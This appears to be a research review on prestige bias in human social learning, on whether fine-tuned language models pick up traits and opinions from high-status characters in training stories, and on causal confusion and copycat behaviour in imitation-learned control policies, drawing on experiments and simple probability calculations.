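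In ordinary chats with a confused user, the fine-tuned model mentioned the elite helpers' animal 49.6% of the time and the other helpers' animal 21.7% of the time, which looks like prestige bias. But the stories mention the university objects five to eight times each, far more than normal writing would, so a passing mention might have a smaller effect.

*Story Imprinting* favours another explanation, that the Assistant takes on traits from characters who resemble it. In a related experiment on another model, Kimi-K2.6, the Assistant adopted a helpful character's quirk in about 50% of conversations and a dismissive character's in about 10%. When the researchers instructed the same model to be dismissive, it switched to the dismissive character's quirk. The model had therefore learned both quirks, and the character it was playing affected which one it showed. Under this explanation, the Assistant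 resembles graduates of elite universities, although nobody trained it to claim a degree.

A model told to play a Northern Iowa graduate should switch to the less famous universities' animal if resemblance determines whom it copies, but stick with the elite universities' animal if prestige does.

The stories also pose a problem for the persona selection model. Its rule concerns what sort of character would give a certain answer, but here the answer was a whole story, and an author can write about a man obsessed with otters without sharing his obsession. *Story Imprinting* notes a possible conflict with the model because the characters in the stories were all humans rather than AIs.

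The fine-tuned model also picked up the characters' opinions. In another set of stories, some characters argued for putting future generations first and others for helping people alive today. When the future-focused characters came from elite universities, the model gave future-focused answers to open questions 54.8% of the time, against 27.5% when the researchers assigned universities at random. When the elite characters argued for people alive today, the figure was 21.1%. But when the model had to choose between two charities, it chose the future-focused one 71.8% of the time with future-focused elite characters, 69.2% with random universities and 44.8% with elite characters who argued for people alive today, so nearly all the change here came from that last group.

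The model might have been deferring to prestigious sources. *Story Imprinting* gives a reason to doubt this. Slocum and colleagues found in 2025 that the credibility of the people behind a claim in training documents made little difference to whether models believed it. But each of those training sets covered a single claim, so the finding may not apply when Yale graduates argue for one position and Wichita State graduates argue for the opposite.

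## The view that following status cues is a reasonable guess about reliability

A woman with chest pain has good reason to believe a cardiologist over a neighbour, even if she can't follow the cardiologist's reasoning, because cardiologists are right about hearts more often. On this view, people and language models that give weight to titles and reputations are mostly doing the same, using the evidence they have about who is likely to be right. Deference then needs no special explanation, and it is a fault only when they give these cues too much or too little weight.

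### When changing an answer is correct

Suppose a learner is 90% sure that the answer to a question is X, the only alternative is Y, and a source says Y. If the source is right 80% of the time on questions like this one, Bayes' rule gives

P(X | source says Y) = (0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) ≈ 0.69

The learner should become less sure but stick with X. If the source is right 95% of the time, the same calculation gives X a probability of 0.32, and the learner should switch to Y. Because the learner started out 90% confident in X, the source must be right more than 90% of the time to justify switching. A source that is right half the time should not change the learner's confidence, and one that is right only 30% of the time should make the learner surer of X.

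A changed answer alone therefore doesn't show bias. If a language model answers X, reads that a professor prefers Y, and changes its answer to Y, it may be right to switch. Audits that swap the author's name on a fixed text can show that the name affects the response, but not by themselves how much it should.

A better test holds the title fixed and varies the track record. Suppose one professor got 95 of the last 100 questions right and another got 60. A learner who starts 90% sure of X should fall to 32% when the first professor disagrees, but only to 86% when the second does. If the learner ends up at 50% both times, they are responding to the title and ignoring the track record.

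The track record has to be long, because when it is short, a title is still reasonable evidence of reliability. Suppose a learner gives its past experience of professors the weight of ten answers from a new professor, eight of them right, and its past experience of students the weight of ten answers from a new student, six of them right. If the new professor and the new student each get two out of five questions right, the learner should still expect 67% accuracy from the professor and 53% from the student. If each gets 40 out of 100 right instead, the estimates should be 44% and 42%, and the title should hardly matter. With a language model, a researcher could put the track record in the prompt, which tests status deference, or build it into the training text, which can also test source weighting.

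In *The emergence and adaptive use of prestige* (Brand, Heap and colleagues, 2020), 269 participants took a 100-question online quiz in groups of up to ten and could copy another player's answer instead of giving their own. During the first 40 questions, some groups could see players' scores when choosing whom to copy, while others saw only random ID numbers. After that, participants who wanted to copy could check either how often each player had been copied earlier or other information.

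When copy counts (how often others had been copied) were based on scores and the alternative was ID numbers, participants chose the counts about 96% of the time, according to the fitted model. When they could see the scores directly, they chose the counts about 3% of the time. Both results fit the idea that people treat popularity as a stand-in for success.

The result for uninformative copy counts is less clear. When the counts were based only on ID numbers, Brand and colleagues found no reliable preference for them, but their best estimate was still 83%, with an interval from 45% to 97%, so participants may well have favored popularity even when it was uninformative. In a pilot study, players looked at other people's hobbies as often as at copy counts, which also went against the prediction.

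*Trusting the experts* (Brand, Mesoudi and Morgan, 2021), a follow-up study, gives the view stronger support. Participants most preferred copy counts earned on the same quiz topic, followed by counts from all topics together, counts from a different topic, and finally random ID numbers. This order matches how informative the counts were likely to be. In the earlier quiz, players' scores in the two rounds had correlated at 0.55 to 0.78 within a topic and at 0.24 to 0.6 between topics, though nobody told the participants this. It may therefore be reasonable to give some weight to what an expert on the Ming dynasty says about student activism.

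### Whether a separate prestige bias explains anything more

If people rely on reputation when it is informative and drop it when they have something better, it's unclear why we need a special bias to explain their behavior. *Rethinking prestige bias* (Chellappoo, 2020) argues that much of the human evidence can be explained just as well by supposing that people pursue their goals with the information they have. Someone who wants to make good arrowheads might ask friends, experiment, or watch the best maker in the village, depending on what seems likely to work.

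Chellappoo argues that if "prestige bias" means only that people copy the prestigious more than others, the term describes a pattern without explaining it. To explain the pattern, the bias has to be more like an automatic habit. People would then copy the prestigious even when their prestige no longer reflected their skill, would copy many of their traits at once, and might not know they were doing it. But few of Stephen Hawking's admirers try to copy him, and people copy Kylie Jenner's make-up without copying her business practices.

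One of Chellappoo's two main cases comes from Fiji, where pregnant women avoid certain marine species that can carry dangerous toxins. They learn these taboos from female relatives and from a few respected "wise women", and the anthropologists who studied them interpreted this as prestige bias. Chellappoo compares them with an imagined woman in Cambridge who consults her mother, her doctor and the National Health Service website before giving up brie. It would seem odd to say she has an unconscious bias. She wants a healthy baby and is asking people who are likely to know, and the same explanation works for the women in Fiji.

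The comparison shows that an automatic bias isn't needed to explain the behaviour, though there may still be one. The woman in Cambridge could be following a habit and supplying the reasons afterwards. Chellappoo accepts that evidence that people are unaware of what influences them would support prestige bias, and mentions some. Reddit users ranked social influence low among their reasons for upvoting posts, yet an earlier experiment had found that artificially adding upvotes made further upvotes more likely. Clear evidence that people copy more useless actions from high-status people than from others would also support a bias.

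The other case is an experiment in which people designing virtual arrowheads tended to copy designs that others had supposedly looked at for longer. Chellappoo replies that participants had to read and interpret these viewing times, which suggests deliberate reasoning, and that they may just have been following the majority. The experiment also risks circularity, because it measured prestige by attention on the basis of the theory that prestigious people attract attention. Chellappoo compares this to defining depression as low serotonin and then testing whether the two are connected.

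But the arrowhead experiment fits poorly with Chellappoo's account too. In the last part, participants could see how well each design had scored, yet they used the viewing times about as much as the scores, although the computer had generated the times at random. People who were reasoning well should have switched to the scores. Jiménez and Mesoudi suggest that participants may have got used to relying on viewing times, because they had seen no scores until then.

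Defenders of prestige bias can reply that if a bias is just a tendency to copy some people more than others, the woman in Cambridge is biased towards doctors, and the disagreement is only about the mental process behind her choice. They can also say that natural selection favoured admiration because it led people to learn from the skilled. The woman's reasons would then explain how she chose, and evolution would explain why such choices come naturally. Chellappoo answers that admiration could equally be a by-product of general intelligence.

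Jiménez and Mesoudi have also narrowed the theory's predictions. They now expect people to rely on prestige more when it correlates well with success, when the task is hard, and when skill varies widely within the group. These predictions fit the evidence better, but as Chellappoo points out, the behavior they describe is also closer to what a sensible reasoner would do.

Perhaps the two accounts describe different learners. According to *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, social learning biases are either innate and general or learned from one's culture and specific to a subject. Young children might then simply tend to copy whoever others are watching, while adults follow rules about whom to trust on which subject. *Children transition from simple associations to explicitly reasoned social learning strategies* places the change between the ages of four and eight. Evidence from other animals could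 help, but in the best-known experiment, *Prestige Affects Cultural Learning in Chimpanzees* (Horner, Proctor and colleagues, 2010), the chimpanzee that others copied was older, ranked higher and had a record of success, so it is hard to say which of these mattered.

A language model might fit neither description. If titled sources tended to be more accurate in its training text, it could learn a habit of deferring to titles that works well without any reasoning when it answers. The track-record test is useful partly because researchers can apply it without settling whether the deference is deliberate.

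### What happens when people copy each other's attention

Reputation is a reasonable guide only while it stays connected to performance, and that depends partly on which cues people use. Nakata and colleagues simulated 100 agents, each with one of two traits, neither better than the other. At every step each agent picks a demonstrator and takes on its trait, and each trait then has a small chance of changing at random. The probability of picking agent k is

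qₖ = vₖ^ξ / Σⱼ vⱼ^ξ

where v is an agent's prestige and ξ is the strength of the bias. In the version with first-order cues, such as titles, ten agents permanently have a prestige of 10 and the other ninety have 1. The prestigious ten get 10% of the picks when ξ is 0, about 22% when it is 0.4, and about 53% when it is 1. In the version with second-order cues, everyone starts with a prestige of 1, and after that an agent's prestige is the number of times agents have picked it before.

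When random changes were rare, at 0.05% per step, one trait spread to nearly everyone in both versions and was occasionally replaced by the other. At 1% per step, with ξ at 0.4, neither trait became clearly dominant under first-order cues. Under second-order cues, one trait still took over, but which trait dominated changed often and suddenly. With ξ at 1, more than 80% of the population could switch traits in a single step.

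This is because second-order prestige was concentrated in very few agents, so a random change in one of them could spread through the whole group. Nakata and colleagues think this inequality matters more than changes in prestige over time, and they expect fixed but very unequal prestige to have a similar effect. They also admit that their second-order version is too extreme, since nearly everyone ended up copying the same agent.

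Because neither trait was better, the simulation can't show popularity drawing people away from skill. Egozi and Ram (2023), in *Prestige bias in cultural evolutionary dynamics*, modelled learners who choose one after another, weighing how successful each candidate looks against how many earlier learners chose that candidate. They found that success acts like natural selection, while the number of copiers acts like genetic drift, the random fluctuation that is strongest in small populations. A population of N learners who put a weight of α on success fluctuates like one of size

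Nₑ = αN + (1 − α)

With 1,000 learners and α at 0.1, that is about 101. Suppose 100 of them have a slightly better technique that makes them half a percent more attractive to copy. By Egozi and Ram's formula, the technique has a 63% chance of spreading to everyone if learners look only at success, and a 15% chance if they give success a weight of 0.1. A technique with no advantage would have a 10% chance. In this model, following the crowd makes the outcome depend much more on luck, but it doesn't favour bad techniques.

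Egozi and Ram also found support for following the crowd. When each learner could choose the best weight, later learners relied more on earlier choices and made smaller errors. But the simulation computed those weights using the ideal trait, which a real learner wouldn't know, so this result is a best case.

### When status stops tracking skill

When people pay attention to someone because others do, that person's reputation looks better supported than it is. Suppose two professors, each right 80% of the time, tell the learner from the first example that the answer is Y. If they judged independently, the probability of X should fall from 90% to 36%. If the second merely repeated the first, it should fall only to 69%. Similarly, a paper's hundred citations may come from a hundred careful readers, or from a few careful readers and many people who copied their references.

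Somebody also has to be able to see who is good. In the 2020 quiz, the three highest scorers all happened to be in groups that couldn't see scores, and other players copied them only two, three and five times.

Status cues can also go out of date when conditions change. Jiménez and Mesoudi describe research among the Tsimane of the Bolivian Amazon, where good hunters still receive respect, but influence in village disputes now comes from formal education and fluent Spanish rather than hunting. A newcomer who copied the most respected men might learn skills that mattered more to the previous generation. The Tsimane seem to have changed whom they follow faster than whom they admire. A language model trained on decades of text could have a similar problem if a profession's reputation in that text reflects how reliable the profession used to be.

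Other cues fail because they are easy to fake. Suppose 10% of the people who write about a subject are experts, and all the experts sound confident, as do 10% of the rest. Then 53% of the confident writers are experts. If half of the non-experts learn to sound confident, that share falls to 18%. Jiménez and Mesoudi warn that people have more reason to fake confidence when prestige brings material benefits. They consider generosity much harder to fake, because it is difficult for people to give away what they don't have. Even other people's admiration is easier to fake online, where a few false upvotes can attract real ones.

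## Do people copy the prestigious, and do they copy useless actions too?

The idea that machines might copy status markers is borrowed from a claim about people, and experiments support part of that claim. Children and adults favour demonstrators whom others watch or copy, although the effect is often modest and shrinks once they can see who is good at the task. There is much weaker evidence that they copy useless actions more from prestigious people than from anyone else, which is the part of the claim most important to the comparison with machines.

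### Children and the adult whom others watch

*Prestige-biased cultural learning* (Chudek, Heller and colleagues, 2012) reports the first direct tests of prestige bias in children. The researchers showed 23 three- and four-year-olds a video of two adults playing with a toy in different ways on opposite sides of a room. Two bystanders came in, ignored one adult and did nothing but watch the other for ten seconds. The children then saw each adult alone, making choices. For example, one adult made a disgusted face at a cup of blue water and drank the yellow, and the other did the opposite. An experimenter then offered the child the same choice.

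The odds that a child copied an adult were 2.37 times as high if the bystanders had watched that adult (95% interval 1.22 to 4.58). This sounds like a bigger effect than it is. With only two adults, every choice in favour of one is a choice against the other, so the ratio counts the same preference twice. If p is the share of choices that followed the watched adult, then

(p / (1 − p))² = 2.37

which makes p about 0.61, when chance would make it 0.5. The interval runs from about 52% to 68%.

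The effect was stronger for using a new toy (odds ratio 8.25) than for food and drink (4.09), but both estimates are very uncertain because there were so few children. The interval for the toy runs from 1.15 to 59. Bystanders made no detectable difference to word learning. When each adult used the made-up word "stroop" for a different object, the children slightly favoured the adult whom the bystanders had ignored. The word test always came after the toy and drink tests, so the children may just have been tired.

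Chudek and colleagues then tested 48 more children. Some saw three bystanders watch one woman draw and build things, and others saw them watch her eat and drink. All the children then took tests on both kinds of activity. In one test, two women each reached for a different handle on a sticker machine, and the video stopped before the children could see whether either handle worked. When the test matched the activity the bystanders had watched, the children followed the watched woman 69% of the time. When it didn't match, they followed her 52% of the time, which is no better than chance.

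This fits poorly with the theory that learners copy many of a prestigious person's habits because they can't tell which ones matter. A child who copies a woman's way of using a machine but not her choice of snack is already being selective. The result also counts against the simpler explanation that being watched made the woman easier to remember, since children should then have copied her more in both kinds of test.

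The children didn't seem to know what had influenced them. When the experimenter asked whom the bystanders had looked at, only 22 of the 48 named one of the women, and just 12 of those were right. They also didn't prefer the watched woman as a playmate. These results fit an automatic habit better than Chellappoo's account, in which people reason about who is likely to know, though a small child may notice a cue, use it, and forget it a few minutes later.

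### Adults given a random reputation

The arrowhead experiment that Chellappoo criticised comes from Atkisson, O'Brien and Mesoudi's *Adult Learners in a Novel Environment Use Prestige-Biased Social Learning* (2012). They had 113 American students design virtual arrowheads over three seasons of 30 hunts each. A hunt earned up to 1,000 calories, depending on how close the arrowhead came to a hidden best design. Adjusting the design by trial and error used 167 calories, while copying used none. Students who chose to copy could check randomly generated viewing times for five arrowheads, which supposedly came from other players. Atkisson and colleagues left out the 27% of students who said afterwards that they hadn't believed the other players were real.

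The statistical analysis compared four of the arrowheads with the fifth. For each of the four, every extra second of viewing time raised the odds that a student would choose it over the fifth by 2.2% to 4.8%, depending on the arrowhead. Ten extra seconds would raise the odds by roughly 24% to 60%. Only two of the four estimates were statistically significant, so the support for prestige bias is weaker than the paper's title suggests.

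Students in the last season seemed to use viewing times about as much as success scores. Atkisson and colleagues inferred this because a statistical model based on viewing times predicted the students' choices about as well as one based on scores (the log-likelihoods were −668.5 and −669.1, where higher means a better fit).

These numbers could also mean that students made little use of either cue in the last season. The viewing times were random, so they carried no information about the scores. If students were using both cues, a model with both should have predicted their choices much better than a model with either one. Its log-likelihood was −665.3, only 3 or 4 better than the single-cue models, although it had 20 more parameters. Twenty useless parameters would typically improve the log-likelihood by about 10 by fitting noise. A model with neither cue would have helped to settle whether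 students used either one, but Atkisson and colleagues compared only these three.

The students were also more likely to copy when their recent hunts had gone badly. They did not rely more on viewing times after the best design changed, even though one might expect people to turn to reputation when their own knowledge goes out of date.

### Reputations that people earn from each other

Testing random reputations is odd because real reputations usually have some basis. In the 2020 quiz by Brand and colleagues, reputations arose from the players' own choices. Players preferred copy counts to random ID numbers when the counts were based on scores, but ignored the counts when they could see the scores.

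Reputations also formed quickly in the quiz. In 16 of the 20 groups where players could see scores in the first round, the others copied one player more than ten times. This happened in 2 of the 10 groups where players saw only ID numbers. When players in the score-based groups looked at copy counts in the second round, they copied the most-copied person available about 98% of the time.

Yet players rarely copied at all. In the second round, they copied on 13.5% of questions when they had informative copy counts but no scores, on 15% when they could see scores as well, and on 9% when they had neither. Of the 225 people who finished, 68 never copied anyone. Average scores in the three conditions were 69.7%, 69.5% and 66.9%, too close to tell apart reliably. Prestige can therefore almost completely determine whom people copy but have little effect on their answers.

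The 2021 quiz tested whether a reputation carries over from one subject to another. According to the fitted model, players who decided to copy chose reputations from the same topic over reputations from a different topic about 95% of the time. When the only alternative was a random ID number, they chose the different-topic reputation about 89% of the time. The second result is weaker evidence that prestige crosses domains than it seems, because Brand and colleagues found that players in that condition copied on only 7% of questions, compared with 14% to 20% in the others, and otherwise used their own guess.

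Players may even have given too much weight to the topic. A player's overall first-round score predicted their second-round geography score better than their first-round geography score did (correlations of 0.59 and 0.47), probably because it came from four times as many questions. But when players had to choose between an overall reputation and a reputation on the current topic, they chose the topic about 94% of the time, presumably because of a general sense that geography experts know geography.

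Established groups behave similarly. In an earlier study of clubs in Cornwall, such as chess and rowing clubs, members chose someone to answer bonus quiz questions for the group. They tended to pick the highest scorer on the quiz over the most respected member.

Morgan and colleagues ran a much larger experiment, with 800 people in 80 groups of ten. On each trial, players saw 80 blue and yellow dots for one second and judged which colour was more common. The split was always 42 to 38, and players were right about 65% of the time. In the last 40 of the 50 trials, they then had to copy somebody, after seeing how often the group had copied each member and how accurate each member had been over the last one, three, five or ten trials, depending on the group.

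When players could see accuracy on only one trial, they gave prestige 3.35 times as much weight as accuracy. The ratio fell to 0.70 with three trials, 0.41 with five, and 0.40 with ten. Most of the drop came from the first few extra trials, so even a short track record seems to make people rely less on reputation. Unlike the arrowhead players, these players could see both prestige and accuracy almost from the start of copying, and they adjusted the weights sensibly.

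Two details are less reassuring. First, when prestige influenced a choice, it disproportionately favored the people who had been copied most. Morgan and colleagues estimated the sensitivity to prestige, the exponent s in the formula near the start of the report, at 2.76, so someone who had been copied twice as often as another person had almost seven times as much of this influence (2^2.76 ≈ 6.8). Second, people relied on prestige most when it was least related to skill. In the groups with only one trial to go on, accuracy had at best a weak relationship with prestige (an estimate of 0.08, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.17). With ten trials, the estimate was 0.41.

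The players weren't necessarily foolish. Getting one difficult question right is hardly any evidence of skill, so even a poor reputation system might be a better guide. But even if nobody in a group can recognise skill, some people will still become prestigious, and newcomers will still follow them.

### Whether respected people are more skilled outside the laboratory

Evidence from real communities supports the same conclusion, though it is patchier. Among the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania, researchers had people rank hunters from photographs and then tested the hunters. According to Jiménez and Mesoudi, men with better reputations were better shots with a bow, could pull a heavier bow, and knew more about animal calls, but their eyesight was no better. This is some of the best field evidence because the researchers measured skill directly.

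Other studies measure both skill and prestige by reputation. In three Fijian villages, for example, researchers asked people whom they considered successful at fishing, growing yams and using medicinal plants. The measures of skill and prestige were related, but this may show only that people with a good reputation in one field tend to have one in others. Success at fishing and growing yams was more closely related to prestige than plant knowledge was. This makes sense if reputations form around visible skills, since it is easier to judge a yam than to tell which herb cured a fever.

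A study of the Tsimane in Bolivia found no link between prestige and knowledge of medicinal plants, but it isn't a very good test. Researchers asked villagers to list important men, and 72% of the nominations went to men with formal positions, while only 2.5% were for being knowledgeable. The researchers also counted the most common answer about each plant as correct, so anyone who knew better than the majority would have scored badly.

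A survey of more than 1,000 ethnographic texts on leadership, covering 60 cultures, found that prestige was associated with knowledge and skill, but found little sign that people preferred to copy the prestigious. Jiménez and Mesoudi point out that earlier anthropologists may not have been interested in who copied whom, so they might not have recorded it.

### Whether status makes people copy useless actions

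People do copy useless actions. When the box in an experiment is transparent, so anyone can see that tapping the lid does nothing, chimpanzees tend to skip the tapping, but children still do it. McGuigan, Gladstone and Cook note in *Is the cultural transmission of irrelevant tool actions in adult humans* that adults also often copy irrelevant tool actions, even though this makes them less efficient. It is harder to tell whether people do this more when the demonstrator has high status.

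McGuigan (2013), in *The influence of model status on the tendency of young children*, found that five-year-olds copied irrelevant actions more often from their head teacher or class teacher than from a stranger or a researcher who had worked with them the week before. Each child watched a video of one of these adults getting a sticker out of a transparent box with a mixture of necessary and irrelevant actions. The adult's status made no difference to how often children copied the necessary actions.

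Status increased useless copying without increasing useful copying, but this supports the first view less than it seems to. Children couldn't get the sticker without the necessary actions, so most would probably have performed those whoever had shown them, which left little room for status to make a difference.

In *Unselective Overimitators*, Chudek, Baron and Birch (2016) tried to separate prestige from the other differences between a head teacher and a stranger. Children aged two to seven watched two unfamiliar women try to get stickers from a puzzle box. In one condition, bystanders watched one woman closely and ignored the other. In another, one woman said she had obtained five stickers and the other said she had obtained none. According to Jiménez and Mesoudi, older children copied more useless actions than younger ones, but the woman's prestige or success made no difference at any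 age.

Besides having more prestige than the other adults, the teachers in McGuigan's experiment were more familiar to the children and had authority over them. Familiarity alone probably doesn't explain the result, because only the head teacher differed significantly from both the researcher and the stranger, and children presumably spend much more time with their class teacher. Authority seems more likely. A five-year-old who sees the head teacher tap a box three times may think that the head teacher wants them to tap it too. Copying for that reason would be closer to what Henrich and Gil-White call dominance than to prestige.

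A researcher could separate prestige from authority by comparing an adult whom children admire but needn't obey, such as a footballer, with one whom they must obey but don't admire. If prestige matters, children should copy more of the footballer's useless actions.

Another possibility is that about ten seconds of attention from bystanders is too weak a cue to produce overimitation. But a similar cue was strong enough to affect children's choices in 2012. The difference in tasks may explain this. In 2012 the children had to pick one of two options, so copying one adult meant rejecting the other. With a puzzle box, a child can add a useless step and still get the sticker.

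The findings of *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation* (Schleihauf and Hoehl, 2021) fit this explanation. In the study, 89 preschoolers first saw an adult either help or mistreat someone. They copied useless actions equally from the kind and unkind adults, but once they became aware of more than one way to do the task, they preferred the kind adult's way. Who the demonstrator is may therefore matter when children choose between methods, but not when they decide whether to leave out a step. The study tested kindness rather than prestige, so it is only suggestive evidence about prestige.

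These experiments are all hard to generalise from. Marin, Richert and Fong (2026), in *Methodological concerns restrict generalizations about children's overimitation*, point out that most such experiments use a puzzle box with a reward inside, while many cultural practices, such as religious rituals, have no visible result. Researchers also usually record only whether a child copied an action, so a child who taps the box once gets the same score as one who taps it three times, as the adult did. If children copy prestigious adults more precisely, this scoring would miss it. Marin and colleagues also describe the evidence on familiar demonstrators as mixed, with some experiments finding more overimitation of familiar adults and others more of unfamiliar ones.

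For now, the better-controlled test favours the view that children copy useless actions regardless of the demonstrator's status. If so, they resemble a text predictor more than the theory of prestige bias suggests, since a text predictor also learns useless habits no matter who has them. This similarity gives no reason to expect either to learn prestigious people's habits first.

### Prestige compared with content

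In most experiments where status made a difference, people had trouble judging what they were copying. A child can't tell which handle works, and a quiz player who copies usually doesn't know the answer. When people can judge the content for themselves, prestige seems to matter less.

Acerbi and Tehrani (2018) tested this with quotations. They first had people rate quotations without names, then had others rate the same quotations with either a famous name, such as Vincent van Gogh, or an invented one, such as Winston Perkins. Jiménez and Mesoudi report that the names made no significant difference, and that the ratings of the unnamed quotations predicted how much people liked the named ones. But no one gains or loses anything by liking a quotation, and judging one takes no expertise. Some participants may also have assumed that Winston Perkins was a famous person they hadn't heard of.

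*Prestige and content biases together shape the cultural transmission of narratives* (Berl, Samarasinghe and colleagues, 2021) measured memory instead of liking. The researchers commissioned two creation stories of about 850 words each, and 163 people in Britain and the United States listened to both. Each person heard one story in Received Pronunciation, the traditional prestige accent of England, and the other in a regional accent usually rated less prestigious. After a memory game of about five minutes, participants retold the story aloud, and the researchers checked which of its roughly 270 statements they remembered.

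On average, people remembered about 14% of the statements. The prestigious accent multiplied the odds of remembering a statement by 1.16. Information about survival multiplied them by 1.86, and violations of biology, the strongest kind of content, by 7.56. If a plain statement in the regional accent had a 14% chance of being remembered, the prestigious accent would raise that chance to about 16%, information about survival to 23%, and a violation of biology to 55%.

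These numbers compare a particular difference in accent with particular kinds of content, so they don't prove that content in general is several times as powerful as prestige. A stranger with a posh accent has less prestige than, for example, a Nobel laureate. Berl and colleagues also suggest that listeners may not have treated accent as a sign of who was worth learning creation stories from. All the measured factors together, including content, accent and the listener's background, explained only about 11% of the variation in what people remembered. Much of the rest came from differences between individual listeners and between individual statements.

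The accent did make a clear difference to statements without any of the attention-grabbing kinds of content. Similarly, with the coloured dots, reputation mattered most when players had little other information.

Prestige can influence experts more than laypeople. In an experiment that Jiménez and Mesoudi describe, laypeople and art experts looked at portraits of women, and some of them were told that the portraits belonged to the Museum of Modern Art in New York. The museum's name had little effect on laypeople, who preferred the more attractive faces. The experts appreciated the portraits more when they thought the museum owned them. Experts may care more about judging art correctly, although it's hard to define a correct judgment in their field. Knowing what the museum collects is also part of their expertise.

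Prestige may affect decisions more than it affects liking or memory. Jiménez and Mesoudi mention an exploratory finding that anti-vaccination messages especially influenced people's vaccination decisions when they came from doctors, even though such messages didn't spread better in general. Vaccination decisions are important, and most people can't check the medical evidence themselves.

Prestige is therefore likely to matter most when people have to rely on somebody and can judge neither the advice nor the adviser's record. It can then outweigh direct evidence by more than three to one, as it did when the dot players had seen only one earlier answer. When people can see a few more results, or can judge the content, prestige usually has little influence. An experiment that gives people a famous name and little else will tend to find a large prestige effect, so finding one in a language model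 under the same conditions wouldn't show that the model is unusually sensitive to prestige.

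## Do imitation-trained control policies learn the cause of an action or its correlates?

Imitation-trained control policies learn whatever best predicts the demonstrator's actions in the recordings, which is sometimes something the demonstrator never paid attention to. The evidence comes from video games, robots and self-driving cars, where researchers can change the surroundings and see what a system was relying on. None of these experiments involves prestige, but they show when an imitator relies on a superficial sign instead of the cause of the action.

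### The dashboard light

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes two systems that learn to drive from the same recordings. One sees the road and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. The other sees the same picture with the dashboard covered. Both reproduce the recorded driving accurately, but only the system with the covered dashboard drives well on the road, because the other has learned to brake when the light is on.

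A policy is a rule for choosing actions from observations. The causes are the parts of an observation that influence the expert's action, such as a pedestrian in the road, and the nuisance variables are the parts that don't, such as a light that comes on when the driver brakes. A nuisance variable can still predict the action well. When the driver brakes for a pedestrian, the light comes on, and the driver is still braking a moment later because the pedestrian is still there. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) treats the hazard on the road as a hidden common cause of the braking and the light.

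More recordings of the same driver won't reveal the mistake, because the brake light comes on when the driver brakes in those too. But once the system is driving, its own actions determine what it observes next, and the light stays off until the system brakes. This change in observations between training and deployment is called distributional shift. De Haan and colleagues prove, under mild assumptions, that an imitator must rely on the same inputs as the expert to match the expert's behavior however the inputs change.

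### Why copying the last action scores so well

Suppose a recording has 100 frames, and the expert brakes in two separate stretches of ten frames, neither of them at the start or end. The expert's action changes only four times, so a policy that always repeats the expert's previous action is right in 95 of the 99 transitions, or 96%. It is wrong only when the expert starts or stops braking. If the same policy controls a car that starts with the brake off, it never brakes.

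A policy that detects pedestrians but misclassifies 6 of the 99 frames at random gets 93 right, so by the usual measure it is the worse imitator. On the road, it would brake for about nine frames in each stretch of ten, which is much better than never braking.

Recording more often makes the shortcut look even better. At ten times the frame rate, the action still changes only four times, so repeating the last action is right in 995 of 999 transitions, or 99.6%.

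### Finding the causes by trying them out

De Haan and colleagues deliberately created this problem in five tasks by adding the previous action to the policy's input. The tasks were MountainCar (in which a car has to get up a hill), a simulated hopping robot, and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. In the Atari games, the previous action appeared as a small number in the corner of the screen. Policies with this extra information needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as those without it, or never matched them. In Pong, they predicted the expert's moves in new recordings more accurately but scored lower when they played.

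The proposed remedy starts by training one network to imitate the expert from every possible subset of the inputs:

π_G(X) = f(X ⊙ G, G)

X is the list of inputs, f is the network, and G is the causal graph, written as a list of ones and zeros marking which inputs the policy may use. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying each input by its one or zero. Each time, training uses a new G picked at random from the 2ⁿ possible graphs for n inputs.

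The recordings can't show which graph is right, so the researchers choose a graph, run its policy for one episode, and record the total reward. They then use linear regression to estimate how much each input helps, and favour graphs with helpful inputs in the next episode. This counts as an intervention because the policy, rather than the expert, determines what happens.

Suppose, for illustration, that a policy that uses only the pedestrian earns a reward of 10, one that uses both the pedestrian and the light earns 2, and one that uses only the light, or neither, earns 0. Using the pedestrian raises the average reward from 0 to 6, while using the light lowers it from 5 to 1. The method therefore keeps the pedestrian and drops the light, even if the policy with both inputs best predicted the recordings.

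In MountainCar and the hopping task, this method found the true causes and recovered most of the lost performance within tens of episodes. A rival method, which learns by practising until its behaviour resembles the expert's, needed about 1,500 episodes to do as well at hopping. In Pong and UpNDown, the method did as well as a similar policy that never saw the added number. De Haan and colleagues also tried asking the expert what to do in situations where the candidate policies disagreed most. The expert's answers helped in MountainCar and hopping, but not in the Atari games.

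The method needs inputs that separate causes from nuisance variables, which a camera image doesn't do. When the researchers scrambled MountainCar's inputs so that each mixed the two, the score fell from −137 to −145 when the method learned through practice and from −140 to −165 when it learned by questioning the expert. Input size is another obstacle. *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (2025) builds a search for causes into a newer type of robot policy, but its images become lists of 153,600 numbers, far too many to test every subset.

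### The copycat problem

Past observations should help a driving system because a single frame doesn't show how fast other cars are moving, but they also reveal what the driver has just done. De Haan and colleagues reproduce results from a driving test in the video game GTA V, in which a system that knew the car's past positions predicted the expert's actions better than one that didn't. But it drove about half as far (145 against 269) and had about twice as many collisions, although the collision counts varied a lot.

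Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, called a policy's tendency to repeat its last action the copycat problem. In their example of a car waiting at a red light, such a policy matches the expert at every moment except when the light turns green, when it keeps the car stopped.

To test whether policies were copying their own earlier actions, researchers trained a small network to predict a policy's next action from its previous nine. In all six simulated robot tasks, the imitator was easier to predict than the expert. For the hopping robot, the prediction error was about one-eighth as large for the imitator as for the expert. One walking robot fell because its right knee kept repeating the same movement, and some running robots never started moving.

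A robot that is stuck for some other reason would also act predictably, so the results of Wen and colleagues' remedy are better evidence. They trained the policy's internal representation against a second network, which was trained to predict the previous action from it. The second network also received the current action as input, so the training did not push the policy to discard information about the past that it needed to choose that action. Rewards on the walking task rose from 592 to 1,296, compared with the expert's 2,428. On the running task they rose from 820 to 1,250, close to the expert's 1,336. The humanoid robot's reward rose only from 565 to 671, far below the expert's 4,963.

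In five of the six tasks, policies given two frames did better than policies given one, even without the remedy. The two-frame policies copied too much, but they also learned something useful from the extra frame.

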